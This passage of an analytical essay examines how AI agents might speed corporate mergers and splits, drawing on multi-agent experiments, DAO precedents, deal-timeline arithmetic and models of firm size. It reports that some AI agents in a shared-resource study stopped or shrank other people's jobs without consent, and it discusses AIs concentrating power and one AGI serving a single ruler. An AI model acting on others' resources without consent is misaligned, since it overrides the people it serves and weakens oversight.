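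This matters for splits and mergers because both reassign many tasks at once. If Birch splits into an import business and an export business, the job of checking the whole form may be assigned to neither. The team experiments don't test a restructuring, but they suggest that before the change, someone should name the agent responsible for the whole job and give it the power to act.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

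The agents in those teams had a common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on one resource, as Alder's and Birch's would if they rented the same servers. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, across 77 scenarios. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

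| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals or trips, the coordinator met one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The pattern held for models from other developers, though the size of the gap varied.

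Teams failed for different reasons in different settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. In the group bookings, the person's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often didn't read it until after the order had gone through. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, because they still shared the patients' notes.

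The coordinator both sees everyone's requests and makes every decision, so its advantage over the team is a weaker case for merging than it first appears. Paliskara and colleagues' fixes show that separate agents can often get the same benefit without a full merger. In the computing-budget task, a team leader told to put valuable work first beat the single coordinator in groups of four and eight, even though each person kept an agent. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator. For group bookings, a leader hardly helped, but a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, compared with 46% for simply trying again.

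So Alder and Birch might need only a common rule for their servers, or a scheduler that both obey. They would have reason to prefer this, because a coordinator that reads everyone's requests would also learn what each company wants to hide from the other. The experiments measure how well the group does but not whether each owner would agree to the arrangement, and a merger needs that agreement.

### Manfred registers a company

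These experiments changed software and direction but not the law layer. On 1 May 2026, however, ClawBank, a start-up that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company, reportedly in Ohio. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, cites a CoinDesk report that the agent also obtained a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and held an insured bank account and a crypto wallet.

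The claim that no person was involved comes from ClawBank. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by a blockchain services firm, repeats that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers for the IRS. But the same post mentions that the tax form requires a natural person as the "responsible party". According to rentierdigital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a personal blog, ClawBank's founder Justice Conder signed as legal guarantor. The accounts also disagree on the type of company. The blog calls it an LLC, but Conder, quoted in Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, calls it a corporation. He claims a first only "to the company's knowledge".

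Most likely, the agent, Manfred, filled in and sent the forms, and a person built it, released it and took responsibility for the filing. That would still be a real change at the law layer, since a new legal entity would exist, but it would provide little evidence on whether the law recognises an AI as the one in charge. It also wouldn't be a merger or a split, because Manfred had no earlier company to combine or divide.

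ClawBank later announced that two of its agents had signed a contract with each other for a logo. Conder said that he had told them only to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and that the agents chose the rest. Other firms now sell a similar service. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* invites customers to ask Claude or ChatGPT to form a company and open its bank account. The agent does the paperwork once the customer has decided to found the company.

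### Mergers and splits by vote and code

No merger between two companies run by AI agents seems to have been reported. The nearest precedents for how fast one could happen are blockchain organisations, often called DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations). Their members hold tokens, which are tradable digital units that usually carry votes. Programs on a blockchain hold the treasury and carry out the members' decisions. People propose, debate and vote on the deals, but the code does some of the work of moving money that lawyers and bankers would otherwise do.

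| Case | Proposed | Approved | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and Rari merge | November 2021 | December 2021 | Token exchange from December 2021 |
| Nouns splits | Members begin to sign up in September 2023 | No majority vote needed; 20% of Nouns must join | September 2023 |
| Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean merge tokens | 27 March 2024 | April 2024 | Token exchange from July 2024 |

Fei, which issued a digital currency meant to hold its value against the dollar, merged with Rari, which ran lending pools. Together they managed about $2 billion. After both groups of members voted for the merger, Rari's members could exchange each token for about 26.7 of Fei's, at a rate fixed in the code. Fei members who objected could instead hand in their tokens for a share of the reserves. The merger took about a month, with no competition authority to wait for. The median for mergers between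 very large companies is about six months from signing to closing.

Four months later, on 30 April 2022, hackers took about $80 million from Rari's lending pools. The merged organisation had to decide whether its treasury should repay the victims. Members first supported repayment, then voted it down, and finally approved it in September, after the founders had proposed closing the organisation. A slower merger might not have found the flaw the hackers exploited, though due diligence is meant to find hidden liabilities of this kind. Faster voting did not help members settle who should bear the loss.

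The Nouns split was even faster. Each Noun is a digital picture that carries one vote, and the group's treasury was worth around $50 million. A new rule let dissenters leave with their share of the money once the holders of 20% of the Nouns had signed up. Others then had a week to join them. In September 2023 the holders of more than half the Nouns left, taking about $27 million. Many had bought their Nouns for less than each one's share of the treasury, and they soon withdrew their cash from the new organisation too. The code divided the money as written, and holders used the split largely to cash out.

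Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean all develop AI-related blockchain projects. They planned to form an alliance and replace their three tokens with one, in a deal they valued at about $7.5 billion. The organisations behind the tokens remained separate legal entities, so at most they partly merged their strategies. The token exchange began about three months after the announcement, slightly later than planned.

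Ocean withdrew in October 2025. By then most holders of its token had already exchanged it, and the code had no simple way to reverse the exchange. Fetch.ai accused Ocean of converting about 661 million tokens meant for its community into about 286 million shared tokens and selling many of them. Ocean denied wrongdoing, and the dispute moved towards the courts.

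## How fast could AI-run organisations restructure?

Fei and Rari's merger took about a month, and AI agents could have shortened even the debate and the vote. How much faster a merger or split could become depends on the layer. Agents can copy software in minutes, and they can change who directs whom as soon as the owners agree. A change at the law layer has to wait for every outsider whose approval it needs, which can still take months.

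### Copying and testing the software

Suppose Alder's model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can copy it to another data centre in

8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 80 seconds.

A link that carries one gigabit per second would need a little over two hours.

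The model then has to be loaded from disk into the memory of the chips that will run it. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed this step for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that needs four graphics chips per copy in their set-up. Two existing loading programs took 45 to 117 seconds. Their own program took about 2 seconds, excluding the time to read the file from disk, which it does in advance and which takes one machine about a minute. Once one copy was running, they could copy the model to eight more machines in the same rack in about 0.3 seconds. With the usual method, connecting the machines alone takes 10 to 110 seconds. Zhu and colleagues were testing their own company's product, but even the slowest program took less than two minutes.

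Engineers can also replace the weights of a model already in use. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that sent new weights for a trillion-parameter model from 256 training chips to 128 other chips in 1.3 seconds. Existing systems can take tens to hundreds of seconds. If Alder and Birch had trained a joint model, all their instances could switch to it almost at once.

Memory is usually smaller than the model. If Alder keeps 100 kilobytes on each of a million bookings, its records total 100 gigabytes and cross the 100-gigabit link in 8 seconds. Finding where Birch's records contradict Alder's would take longer. The new instances also need chips. Birch rents servers by the hour, so it might get more within minutes, but if its supplier has none to spare, Birch has to wait or take chips from other work.

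Testing the successor could take much longer than copying it. Suppose each test has one instance process a past shipment, which takes ten minutes, and Alder's 400 instances run the tests in parallel. If *n* independent tests produce no serious errors, the owners can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 error-free tests, or 75 minutes, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000, or just over five days. Both results assume that future shipments resemble the tests. Some mistakes are also discovered only when a customs officer queries a form weeks later, and running more instances doesn't shorten that wait.

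Distilling the two companies' models into one adds a training run, and its rounds have to happen in sequence. The merger needn't wait for this, because Alder and Birch could first put a coordinator above their two unchanged models and train the joint model later. Similarly, a spun-off company often keeps using its parent's payroll system for a while.

### Why a faster stage may barely shorten the deal

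Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part contributed to the total. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run one after another. If stage *i* of a deal takes time *t*<sub>i</sub> and becomes *s*<sub>i</sub> times faster, the whole deal takes

*T* = Σ *t*<sub>i</sub> / *s*<sub>i</sub>.

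A hypothetical deal takes 255 days, in three consecutive stages: 120 days of information work, a 30-day legal wait, and 105 days of outside approvals and consents. This division is an assumption for the arithmetic, and no study has measured it.

| Change | Information work (days) | Legal wait (days) | Approvals and consents (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 105 | 255 |
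| Information work 2 times faster | 60 | 30 | 105 | 195 |
| Information work 1,000 times faster | 0.12 | 30 | 105 | 135.12 |
| Information work 1,000 times faster, approvals 10 times faster | 0.12 | 30 | 10.5 | 40.62 |
| Information work 1,000 times faster, no wait, no outside approvals | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

Making the information work 1,000 times faster saves almost 120 days, but the deal still takes about 135 days. Making it infinitely fast would save only another three hours. For the whole deal to become ten times faster, at least 90% of the original time would have to be in stages that AI can speed up, compared with 47% here.

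If the legal wait ran at the same time as the other approvals, the deal would take 225 days without the faster information work and about 105 days with it.

The last row could describe two small software businesses with one owner. They are far too small to have to report a merger to the US competition authorities, and the owner can make the decision alone. Suppose also that they have no loans, and no contracts that require anyone else's permission. That leaves about three hours of information work, plus copying and testing. She could decide in the morning and have one coordinator running both businesses by the evening. She wouldn't need a legal merger, because she already owns both companies.

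Alder and Birch are also too small to have to report their merger, but their position is different because they have two owners, a bank that has lent Alder money, and contracts with people who may have views on the merger.

### How much faster is due diligence already?

AI could possibly do the first reading of the documents hundreds of times faster than people do. National Law Review's *AI Is Rewiring M&A Practice* describes AI searching hundreds of contracts for those that need a third party's consent, a review that now takes minutes instead of days or weeks. Cutting a 40-hour week of reading to five minutes would make it 480 times faster. But a lawyer still has to check that each clause means what the software reports, and decide how much it matters.

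Amdahl's law applies within this stage too. If a fifth of the 120 days goes to such checks and they stay at human speed, the information work can't take less than 24 days. The deal then takes about 159 days instead of 135.

The experimental evidence on speed comes from smaller tasks. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a randomised trial in which law students worked with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent, or without AI. According to Michigan Law (2025), both tools made the students substantially faster and considerably improved the quality of their work on four of the six tasks. The tools date from 2024, so current ones may well help more.

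Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Room to Report*, tested a newer system, built by a research institute and a law firm, on documents from two real German mergers. The best model's first choice among 72 document types was right for 98% of the files in one merger and 95% in the other. An expert also checked 41 answers that two models had extracted from the documents, and all were correct. With so few answers checked, though, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, by the 3/*n* rule. The system leaves legal assessments and risk ratings to lawyers, and the team has not yet measured how much time it saves.

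AI has more trouble with decisions that depend on many documents at once. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI set-ups on 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity, the business of buying and reselling companies. The tasks take a professional an average of 27 hours each. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria that experts had written, at an average cost of $6.73 per task. In one acquisition, moving the closing date would have let the buyer offer $1.25 million less. Several models noticed that the buyer could choose the date, but none of the leading models acted on it. In a lending task, models used the wrong earnings figure to calculate how much a company could borrow, although their arithmetic was correct.

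Hahn and colleagues work for an AI company. They give no score for human professionals, so the 57.6% doesn't show how far the models fall short of people. One early mistake can also make a model fail many criteria at once. Still, such errors matter more when agents work quickly, because a buyer that signs within hours has little time to notice that the first number was wrong.

People who work on deals report smaller gains than the thousandfold one in the example. In a 2025 survey of 200 people cited in McKinsey's *AI meets M&A* (2026), 46% named faster deal cycles as a benefit of AI in due diligence, with an average gain of 30–50%. If that means 30–50% less time for all the information work, the 255-day deal would take 195 to 219 days. *2025 M&A Report* (Kengelbach, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that many uses of AI in deals were still exploratory. Some law firms are aiming for larger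 gains. Ropes & Gray, for example, is building a tool with OpenAI to produce due diligence reports in hours instead of several days (Sugue, 2026, *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence*), but it has not said when lawyers will start using it.

### Verifying the other side

Alder's agents could read Birch's files quickly, but they would still have to check that the files are accurate. A forged bank statement can look just like a real one, so they would have to ask the bank whether Birch really has $300,000. With Birch's permission, the bank's software could confirm the balance in seconds. The possible customs fine is harder to check, because the authority may not have decided whether to impose it. Alder could use AI to estimate the risk better, or hold back part of the price until the authority decides.

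Agents may also make it safer for the companies to show each other their files. If Alder's staff read Birch's files and the deal falls through, they can't forget what Birch charges its other importers. A short-lived copy of an agent, like the one that could search Alder Cold's records, could read both companies' files and report only whether the deal makes sense. This would be an automated version of the "clean teams" that large companies already use. Birch's owner could then allow a full inspection earlier in the talks, which would save time.

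### Getting everyone's consent

Owners and lenders could let agents decide for them within set limits. Alder's bank might authorise its agent to approve any merger that keeps the company's debts below a third of its assets. Consent would then take seconds, but the bank would really have decided when it set the limit, perhaps long before anyone considered customs fines.

People can delay a merger by bargaining or taking time to decide, as well as by reading slowly. A bank that can block a merger may withhold its consent until it gets a higher interest rate. Birch's owner might want a month to think about selling her company. Better AI advice could help both of them see what a fair offer would be, but neither would have to accept it.

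Contracts create a similar problem on a larger scale. Software can find every contract that a company can't transfer without permission, but someone then has to ask the other side. Suppose Alder needs permission from 40 carriers, and each has a 90% chance of replying within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all of them reply in time is

0.9<sup>40</sup> ≈ 1.5%.

If the chance for each carrier rises to 99%, the chance for all 40 rises to 67%. Agents that could answer for the carriers would therefore help a lot, if the carriers let them. Even then, one carrier could refuse, or agree only at a higher price.

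*Looking back from 2041* is an imagined history, and it does not present its introduction of AI-run companies as a forecast. In it, most countries still require human directors, but many of these directors let AI systems do most or all of their work. Such directors would presumably consent quickly to a restructuring, but their consent would be a weaker check on what the AI systems proposed.

### Physical assets

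A warehouse can change owners without moving, so physical assets often delay integration more than they delay the closing of the deal. If Alder bought a rival with its own warehouses, agents could redraw the delivery routes in minutes, but workers would still need to move the stock, and pallets already at sea would arrive no sooner. A company that is mostly software avoids much of this delay, unless it needs more computing capacity than it can rent and someone has to build and install the machines.

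### Regulators and courts

Regulators can also use AI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* (2026), an official reportedly said in May 2026 that the division was using AI to detect and investigate anticompetitive conduct. Similar tools could shorten in-depth merger reviews, which also involve reading large numbers of documents, although investigating conduct is a different task from approving mergers.

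AI document review could also lead to new disputes, and ComplexDiscovery expects companies to ask how the department trained its model and how often it flags the wrong documents. Companies can use AI to write longer submissions too, which would take up some of the time officials save by reading faster. In court, each side needs a chance to answer the other, and a judge has to weigh the arguments.

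The 30-day wait in the example, by contrast, doesn't depend on how fast anyone reads. Officials can end such a wait early, and lawmakers can change its length. Recent changes in US merger review have come from policy more than from AI. For example, in July 2026 the DOJ returned to narrower in-depth reviews and published a model agreement on timing (Faegre Drinker, *DOJ Returns to Targeted Second Request Investigations, Publishes Model Timing Agreement*, 2026).

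Other changes add work for merging companies. Washington and Colorado now require them to send copies of their federal merger filings to the state attorney general, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026). A faster federal review saves little time if a state then opens its own slow review.

Regulators may also adopt AI at different speeds. *Looking back from 2041* describes a scenario in which Estonia automates its regulators to keep up with automated companies, while regulators in most other countries lag behind. In that case, AI-run organisations would spend a growing share of each deal's duration waiting for officials, and might prefer to restructure where officials are fastest.

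### Combining without a legal merger

Companies can skip many of these steps if they combine their work without merging their legal entities. Kengelbach and colleagues note that experienced dealmakers already use joint ventures and alliances to reduce risk and stay flexible. AI agents could let companies in such arrangements work together much more closely. Alder and Birch could appoint their common coordinator under a one-year contract with spending limits. If both owners agreed and no existing contract prevented it, the coordinator could start work the same day.

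In a "reverse acqui-hire", a company hires another company's key staff, and often licenses its technology, instead of buying the company. Birch could similarly sell Alder a licence to copy its weights and selected memories. Alder would gain much of Birch's customs skill within minutes, while Birch would keep its own copy and its other customers. Alder still couldn't file customs forms for others without a licence to do so, so it might need Birch to file them.

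Regulators have noticed that companies can get much of the effect of a merger in this way. In March 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on its reporting exemptions, including how they should treat reverse acqui-hires, according to Mondaq. If the rules change, some of these faster routes could require the same wait as a merger.

Sharing data is riskier for competitors than for a customer and supplier such as Alder and Birch. The DOJ's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, shows what the limits may be. Under a proposed seven-year settlement described by ComplexDiscovery, RealPage would have to train its pricing models on data at least 12 months old, stop using competitors' private data in real time, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The court was still reviewing the settlement in May 2026.

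If Alder and a rival freight company used one agent to set both their prices, they could face a similar case. After a legal merger, they would be one company and could set their prices together. So direct competitors may have the most to gain from a full legal merger, but regulators are also most likely to examine their mergers closely. Alder and Birch have less need to merge because they could get most of the benefit from a contract, as long as both were willing to renegotiate it each year and accept that the other might leave.

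### Unprecedented speed or gradual change?

Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI firms to grow and coordinate "at unprecedented speed", although Patel gave their overall picture only a 25% chance of being right. In that picture, a firm could copy whole teams that already work well together and replace every middle manager with a copy of its chief AI. A change of direction would then reach the whole firm with almost no misunderstanding.

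Even in his picture, the firm has to deal with outsiders. In one example, the central AI considers buying eBay and simulates the next three years of the market to predict how the FTC would respond. A good prediction could keep the firm from starting a hopeless deal or help it design one that the FTC would accept, but the firm would still need the FTC's decision.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett agrees that AIs will be able to coordinate well, but he expects this ability to grow gradually and to vary between AIs. People would then see power concentrating among AIs and could respond before the harm became extreme. He thinks people will probably hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, long before they can do so perfectly. One critic replied that gradual improvement doesn't prevent advanced AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. That is true,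 but Barnett's argument is mainly about how much warning people would get.

These views are compatible. Dwarkesh describes how a firm might work once AIs are very capable, while Barnett describes how the ability to coordinate might develop before then. Anthropic's experiments with rival agents fit Barnett's view to some extent, since Mythos 5 reached truces far more often than older models did, but a handful of models is too few to show whether the improvement will stay steady. Gradual change could still be fast. If it took two years instead of twenty, regulators might notice it and still not have time to write new rules.

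Gradual progress in AI could also lead to a sudden drop in the time a deal takes. In the 255-day example, speeding up information work brings the total down towards 135 days but never below it. The deal could take three hours if lawmakers then removed the wait and owners, lenders and officials let agents approve it immediately, giving up their own chance to say no.

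## Would the result be a few giant organisations or many small ones?

If agents could restructure within hours, organisations could go on merging and splitting until no further change brought a gain. The result might be one huge company or thousands of tiny ones. AI agents reduce both the cost of managing work inside an organisation, which favours large ones, and the cost of dealing with outsiders, which favours small ones. Coase saw the same difficulty with the telephone, whose effect on the size of firms would depend on which cost it reduced more.

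The two effects can cancel out. Alder buys its customs work from Birch because doing a job in-house would cost $5 more and save only $2 in transaction costs. If agents cut both figures by 90%, in-house work would cost 50 cents more and save 20 cents, so Alder would still buy. If only management became cheaper, Alder would take over the work, since 50 cents is less than $2. The outcome therefore depends on which cost falls further, and that may differ from one trade to the next.

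### Merging and splitting until nothing more pays

*A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation* (Apt and Witzel, 2007) studies what happens when groups follow only two rules. Groups merge if the merged group is better than the separate ones, and a group splits if the parts are better than the whole. "Better" can be defined in several ways, and the simplest is a higher total value across all members.

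The process always stops. Every step raises the total, so the agents can never return to an earlier arrangement, and the number of arrangements is finite (4,213,597 for twelve agents).

Suppose that twelve booking agents can form groups of any size, and that each member of a group of size *n* gets

2*n* − *cn*².

The first term is the benefit of having colleagues, such as shared records of carriers' prices. The second is the burden of coordinating with them, which grows faster than the group. *c* measures how burdensome coordination is, and each member does best in a group of size 1/*c*.

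| Arrangement | Total value at *c* = 1/4 | Total value at *c* = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve agents alone | 21 | 23 |
| Four groups of three | 45 | 63 |
| Three groups of four | 48 | 80 |
| Two groups of six | 36 | 108 |
| One group of twelve | −144 | 144 |

As *c* falls from 1/4 to 1/12, the best arrangement changes in jumps. It is three groups of four until *c* reaches 1/5, then two groups of six until *c* reaches 1/9, and then one group of twelve. The jumps are this large partly because there are only twelve agents. With a million agents, the best group size would grow smoothly for a long time as *c* fell.

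The agents may also stop before they reach the best arrangement. Two groups of sizes *a* and *b* gain by merging only if

*a* + *b* < 4/(3*c*).

At *c* = 1/4 the limit is about 5.3, so groups gain from merging if the result has five or fewer members, and any group of six or more gains by splitting. If the agents form four groups of three, they are stuck at a total of 45, because merging any two groups would make a group of six. To reach 48, one group would have to break up and send one member to each of the other three. Breaking up lowers the total by 6, and the three moves then raise it by 9.

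The loss from a breakup depends on how quickly the agents regroup. Suppose these values are daily profits. If the agents take a year to find new groups, they lose 6 a day for that year and need two more years to earn it back at 3 a day. If they take an hour, they recover the loss in two more hours. Organisations that restructure quickly could therefore reach arrangements that slower ones would never try.

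Apt and Radzik (2006), in *Stable partitions in coalitional games*, had already noted that the result can depend on the order of the steps. Apt and Witzel give a condition under which the order doesn't matter. Inside each group, any two subgroups must do better together than apart, and any set of agents drawn from different groups must do better divided along the existing lines than together. At *c* = 1/12 the group of twelve meets the condition, so the agents end up there whatever order they merge in. At *c* = 1/4 no arrangement meets it, so who works with whom can depend on which steps happen to come first.

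A merger that raises the total can also leave some members worse off. At *c* = 1/4, a group of four raises the total by admitting a fifth agent who works alone, but the original members drop from 4 each to 3.75 while the newcomer rises from 1.75 to 3.75, so somebody has to compensate the original members. Apt and Witzel's results also cover a stricter rule, under which a merger goes ahead only if nobody loses.

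### Why one organisation might absorb the rest

Companies already benefit from being large because they can spread fixed costs over more sales, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do more or less anything a person can. If all of a company's workers were AGIs trying to do what its chief executive wanted, Dai argued, nearly all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear, including office politics and the need to audit staff.

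Copies of one AI that all serve the same person would be enough for this. Their goals wouldn't have to be written down as a formula, unlike in Dai's earlier scheme for merging two AIs by averaging their goals. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

One of the gains he mentioned comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose Alder is the only freight broker on a route and Birch is the only customs broker, neither has any costs of its own, and customers book 100 − *P* shipments at a price of *P* dollars. Birch does best by charging Alder $50 per shipment, and Alder then does best by charging customers $75. They sell 25 shipments and earn $1,875 between them. A merged company would charge $50, sell 50 shipments and earn $2,500. The owners and customers both gain because the merged company adds one profit margin instead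 of two.

However, agents that bargain well could get the same gain without merging. Birch could charge Alder a flat $1,500 and do the paperwork at no extra charge. Alder would then cut its price to $50 and keep $1,000, up from $625, while Birch would get $1,500 instead of $1,250. The argument for a merger is strongest when the companies can't agree on or enforce such a contract.

Dai's argument also covers only conflicts between agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way, as Anthropic's swarms did when 80 copies of one model made hundreds of conflicting changes to the same program. A giant company would need agents that share information well, which loyalty alone doesn't ensure.

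Hadfield and Koh think the obstacles to very large firms may be peculiar to humans, and that AI might increase both the scale and the scope of a firm. Agents produce training data as they work, so a firm with more customers could use the data to improve its agents and copy each improvement to all of them, which would attract more customers. A firm might also expand into more trades, because a model trained for one may turn out to be good at another, and agents may make it cheaper for one firm to maintain many different skills.

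*Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models how firms spread across markets. Each firm owns some scarce capabilities and competes wherever customers value them. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, spin some off into a new firm, or acquire capabilities that nobody holds yet. An industry is stable when none of these moves is profitable. In the model, the upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm both rise abruptly as markets come to value more of the same capabilities.

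The jump happens because different markets value some of the same skills. Suppose freight customers care about delay forecasts and customs clients care about knowledge of tariffs. If neither group values the skill the other wants, a merged company has to maintain both skills and competes no better in either market. Once customs clients want delay forecasts too, the merged company has an advantage over a specialist. If cargo insurers then start to value both skills, the company has a reason to enter insurance, where it may acquire a skill that banks want.

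A standard result about random networks shows how suddenly such links can connect a large share of skills. Suppose there are a very large number of skills and pairs of them are linked at random, where a link means that some market values both. If skills have fewer than one link each on average, even the largest connected cluster contains a negligible share of them. At an average of 1.5 links, one cluster contains about 58% of the skills, and at 2 links about 80%. This is an analogy for the mechanism, not Chen and colleagues' proof, and one firm need not own a whole cluster.

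Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI could push the economy over such a threshold by simultaneously making unrelated skills cheaper to hold and making the same skills useful in more markets. A few conglomerates could then quickly replace many specialised firms. This is still conjecture, but cheaper computing has already had a similar, milder effect. Costas Markides studied more than 20 companies and concluded that digital technology had made it cheaper and simpler to operate in many industries, according to London Business School's *The rise of digital conglomerates* (2026). His examples include Amazon and Alphabet.

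### Why small organisations might survive

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect many companies to shrink. They imagine small specialised agents that communicate through a protocol, a shared set of rules for requesting work and returning results. The user describes a goal, a thin coordinating layer turns it into tasks and checks the results, and competing specialists do the work. The firm is "headless" because the part that users see is separate from the parts that do the work.

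The saving comes from needing fewer connections. If each of *n* specialists needs its own arrangement with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrangements, or 1,225 for fifty specialists. With a common protocol, each specialist connects once, so there are fifty connections. Adding a fifty-first specialist then takes one new connection instead of fifty.

Somebody still has to check the work. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves *k* specialists as

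*bk*<sup>γ</sup> + *dqk*².

The first term covers checks on each specialist's own output. It grows slowly (γ is below 1) if the same tests can serve many tasks. The second covers checks that the specialists' outputs agree, and *q* is the share of specialists whose work has to match. *b* and *d* set how much work each kind of check takes. If both are 1 and γ is ½, a task with sixteen specialists takes 4 units of work to check when nothing has to match, and 132 when half of the specialists' work does. A customs form has to match the booking, the invoice and the insurance, so freight may need more checks for agreement than market research. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their design would fail for bank ledgers and safety-critical control systems.

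They also recognise that AI makes large companies easier to manage. They argue that the balance depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. They expect firms to grow where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing. In medicine, law, compliance and software, where it changes quickly, a company that does everything itself would constantly have to update all its systems, while an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. By this reasoning, Alder might absorb other freight brokers but keep buying from Birch because customs rules change often.

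This argument is less convincing if the large company also runs on copied agents. A company with hundreds of branches could update one customs agent and copy it to all of them, which spreads the cost just as well. The outside specialist would keep an advantage only if it learned more from its varied clients or faced stronger pressure to improve. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure. They make two testable predictions, about the cost of adding a specialist and the cost of coordination per task, but their practical evidence so far is anecdotal.

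Even they expect a few massive companies to run the coordinating layer, with many tiny specialists below them and few medium-sized companies in between. If the company that runs the protocol began to favour its own agents or charge for access, the specialists would be nominally independent but would have nowhere else to sell.

Dwarkesh expects AI firms to be much larger than today's, since a firm that can copy any worker has little reason to pay another firm's markup. But he argues against a single giant because internal planning needs an outside test, an idea he takes from Gwern, and in a market economy profits and losses provide that test. If Alder bought every customs broker in the country, it would set its own internal price for a customs form. With no competitor's price to compare, it might not notice that its department was spending $10 on work that could cost $6. Its service could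 get worse even as its results improved by its own measures.

Customers can still leave as long as a rival offers the whole service. The problem is most serious for a company with no rivals left, or for a state that runs its entire economy through one AI. Dwarkesh suggests that a large firm might let its departments compete and give more money and computing power to those that perform well. That could replace some of the lost competition, but the firm's directors would still choose how to measure performance.

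### Better workers or better teamwork?

It's easy to assume that more capable AIs will build larger organisations. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show why this doesn't follow. The three economists and AI researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, separate competence, which is skill at the work itself, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. In their illustrative example, a firm with *m* workers produces, per worker,

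*L* × e<sup>φ*m*/(1+*m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*y*−1</sup>.

*L* is competence and *y* is the workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The number φ sets the size of that gain and is 7/4 in the example. If *y* is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker is highest when

*m* = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1.

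| Coordination *y* | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Twelve programmers with a coordination of 0.75 produce 59.5 units in two firms of six, but only 57.2 in one firm of twelve. If every worker became ten times as skilled, a firm would produce ten times as much, but the best size would still be six, because competence doesn't appear in the formula for it.

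The outcome changes at a coordination of 1. Imas and colleagues proved, under more general assumptions than this formula, that if AI coordination stays below the threshold, each firm's share of a growing market shrinks towards zero. Above the threshold, a single firm ends up with nearly all of a large enough market, because its cost per unit keeps falling as it grows. Small firms can survive in a small market, which has too few customers for any firm to exploit this advantage.

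They consider today's agents fairly poor at coordinating. They cite studies from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. Current models are better than the ones tested, but the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. The results suggest that agents are still below the threshold, but they don't show how far below, because a failure rate doesn't translate directly into a value of *y*.

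The model also leaves out half of the original problem, because its firms sell to customers but not to each other. Better coordination therefore helps inside a firm but never makes it cheaper to buy from a supplier, which tilts the result towards large firms. The paper stresses that its results are not forecasts, and that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity or rigid supply contracts could each prevent a single giant. Koh is an author of this paper, the chapter with Hadfield and the 2023 model of conglomerates, so the three works are not independent support for a sudden shift.

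### What it would mean for people

A giant company won't necessarily charge high prices. Hadfield and Koh point out that a large firm may have little market power, and that market power doesn't always harm consumers. In Imas and colleagues' model, a firm that supplies the whole market still only breaks even, because if it made a profit, an outsider could offer everyone a better deal and replace it. In practice, the outsider would need chips, data and customers before it could compete, and the giant might already have most of them.

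Control over the organisation may matter more than its prices. Dai thought some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI serving a supreme leader or a small group. Rulers today depend on officials and workers who can refuse orders, and replacing them with AI copies that all obey one person would remove that check. Dai expected such countries to outcompete those unwilling to do the same. But if several countries with equally capable AI centralised their economies, none would gain a lasting lead from it, and each would have concentrated power at home and lost the outside test that Gwern thought planners need.

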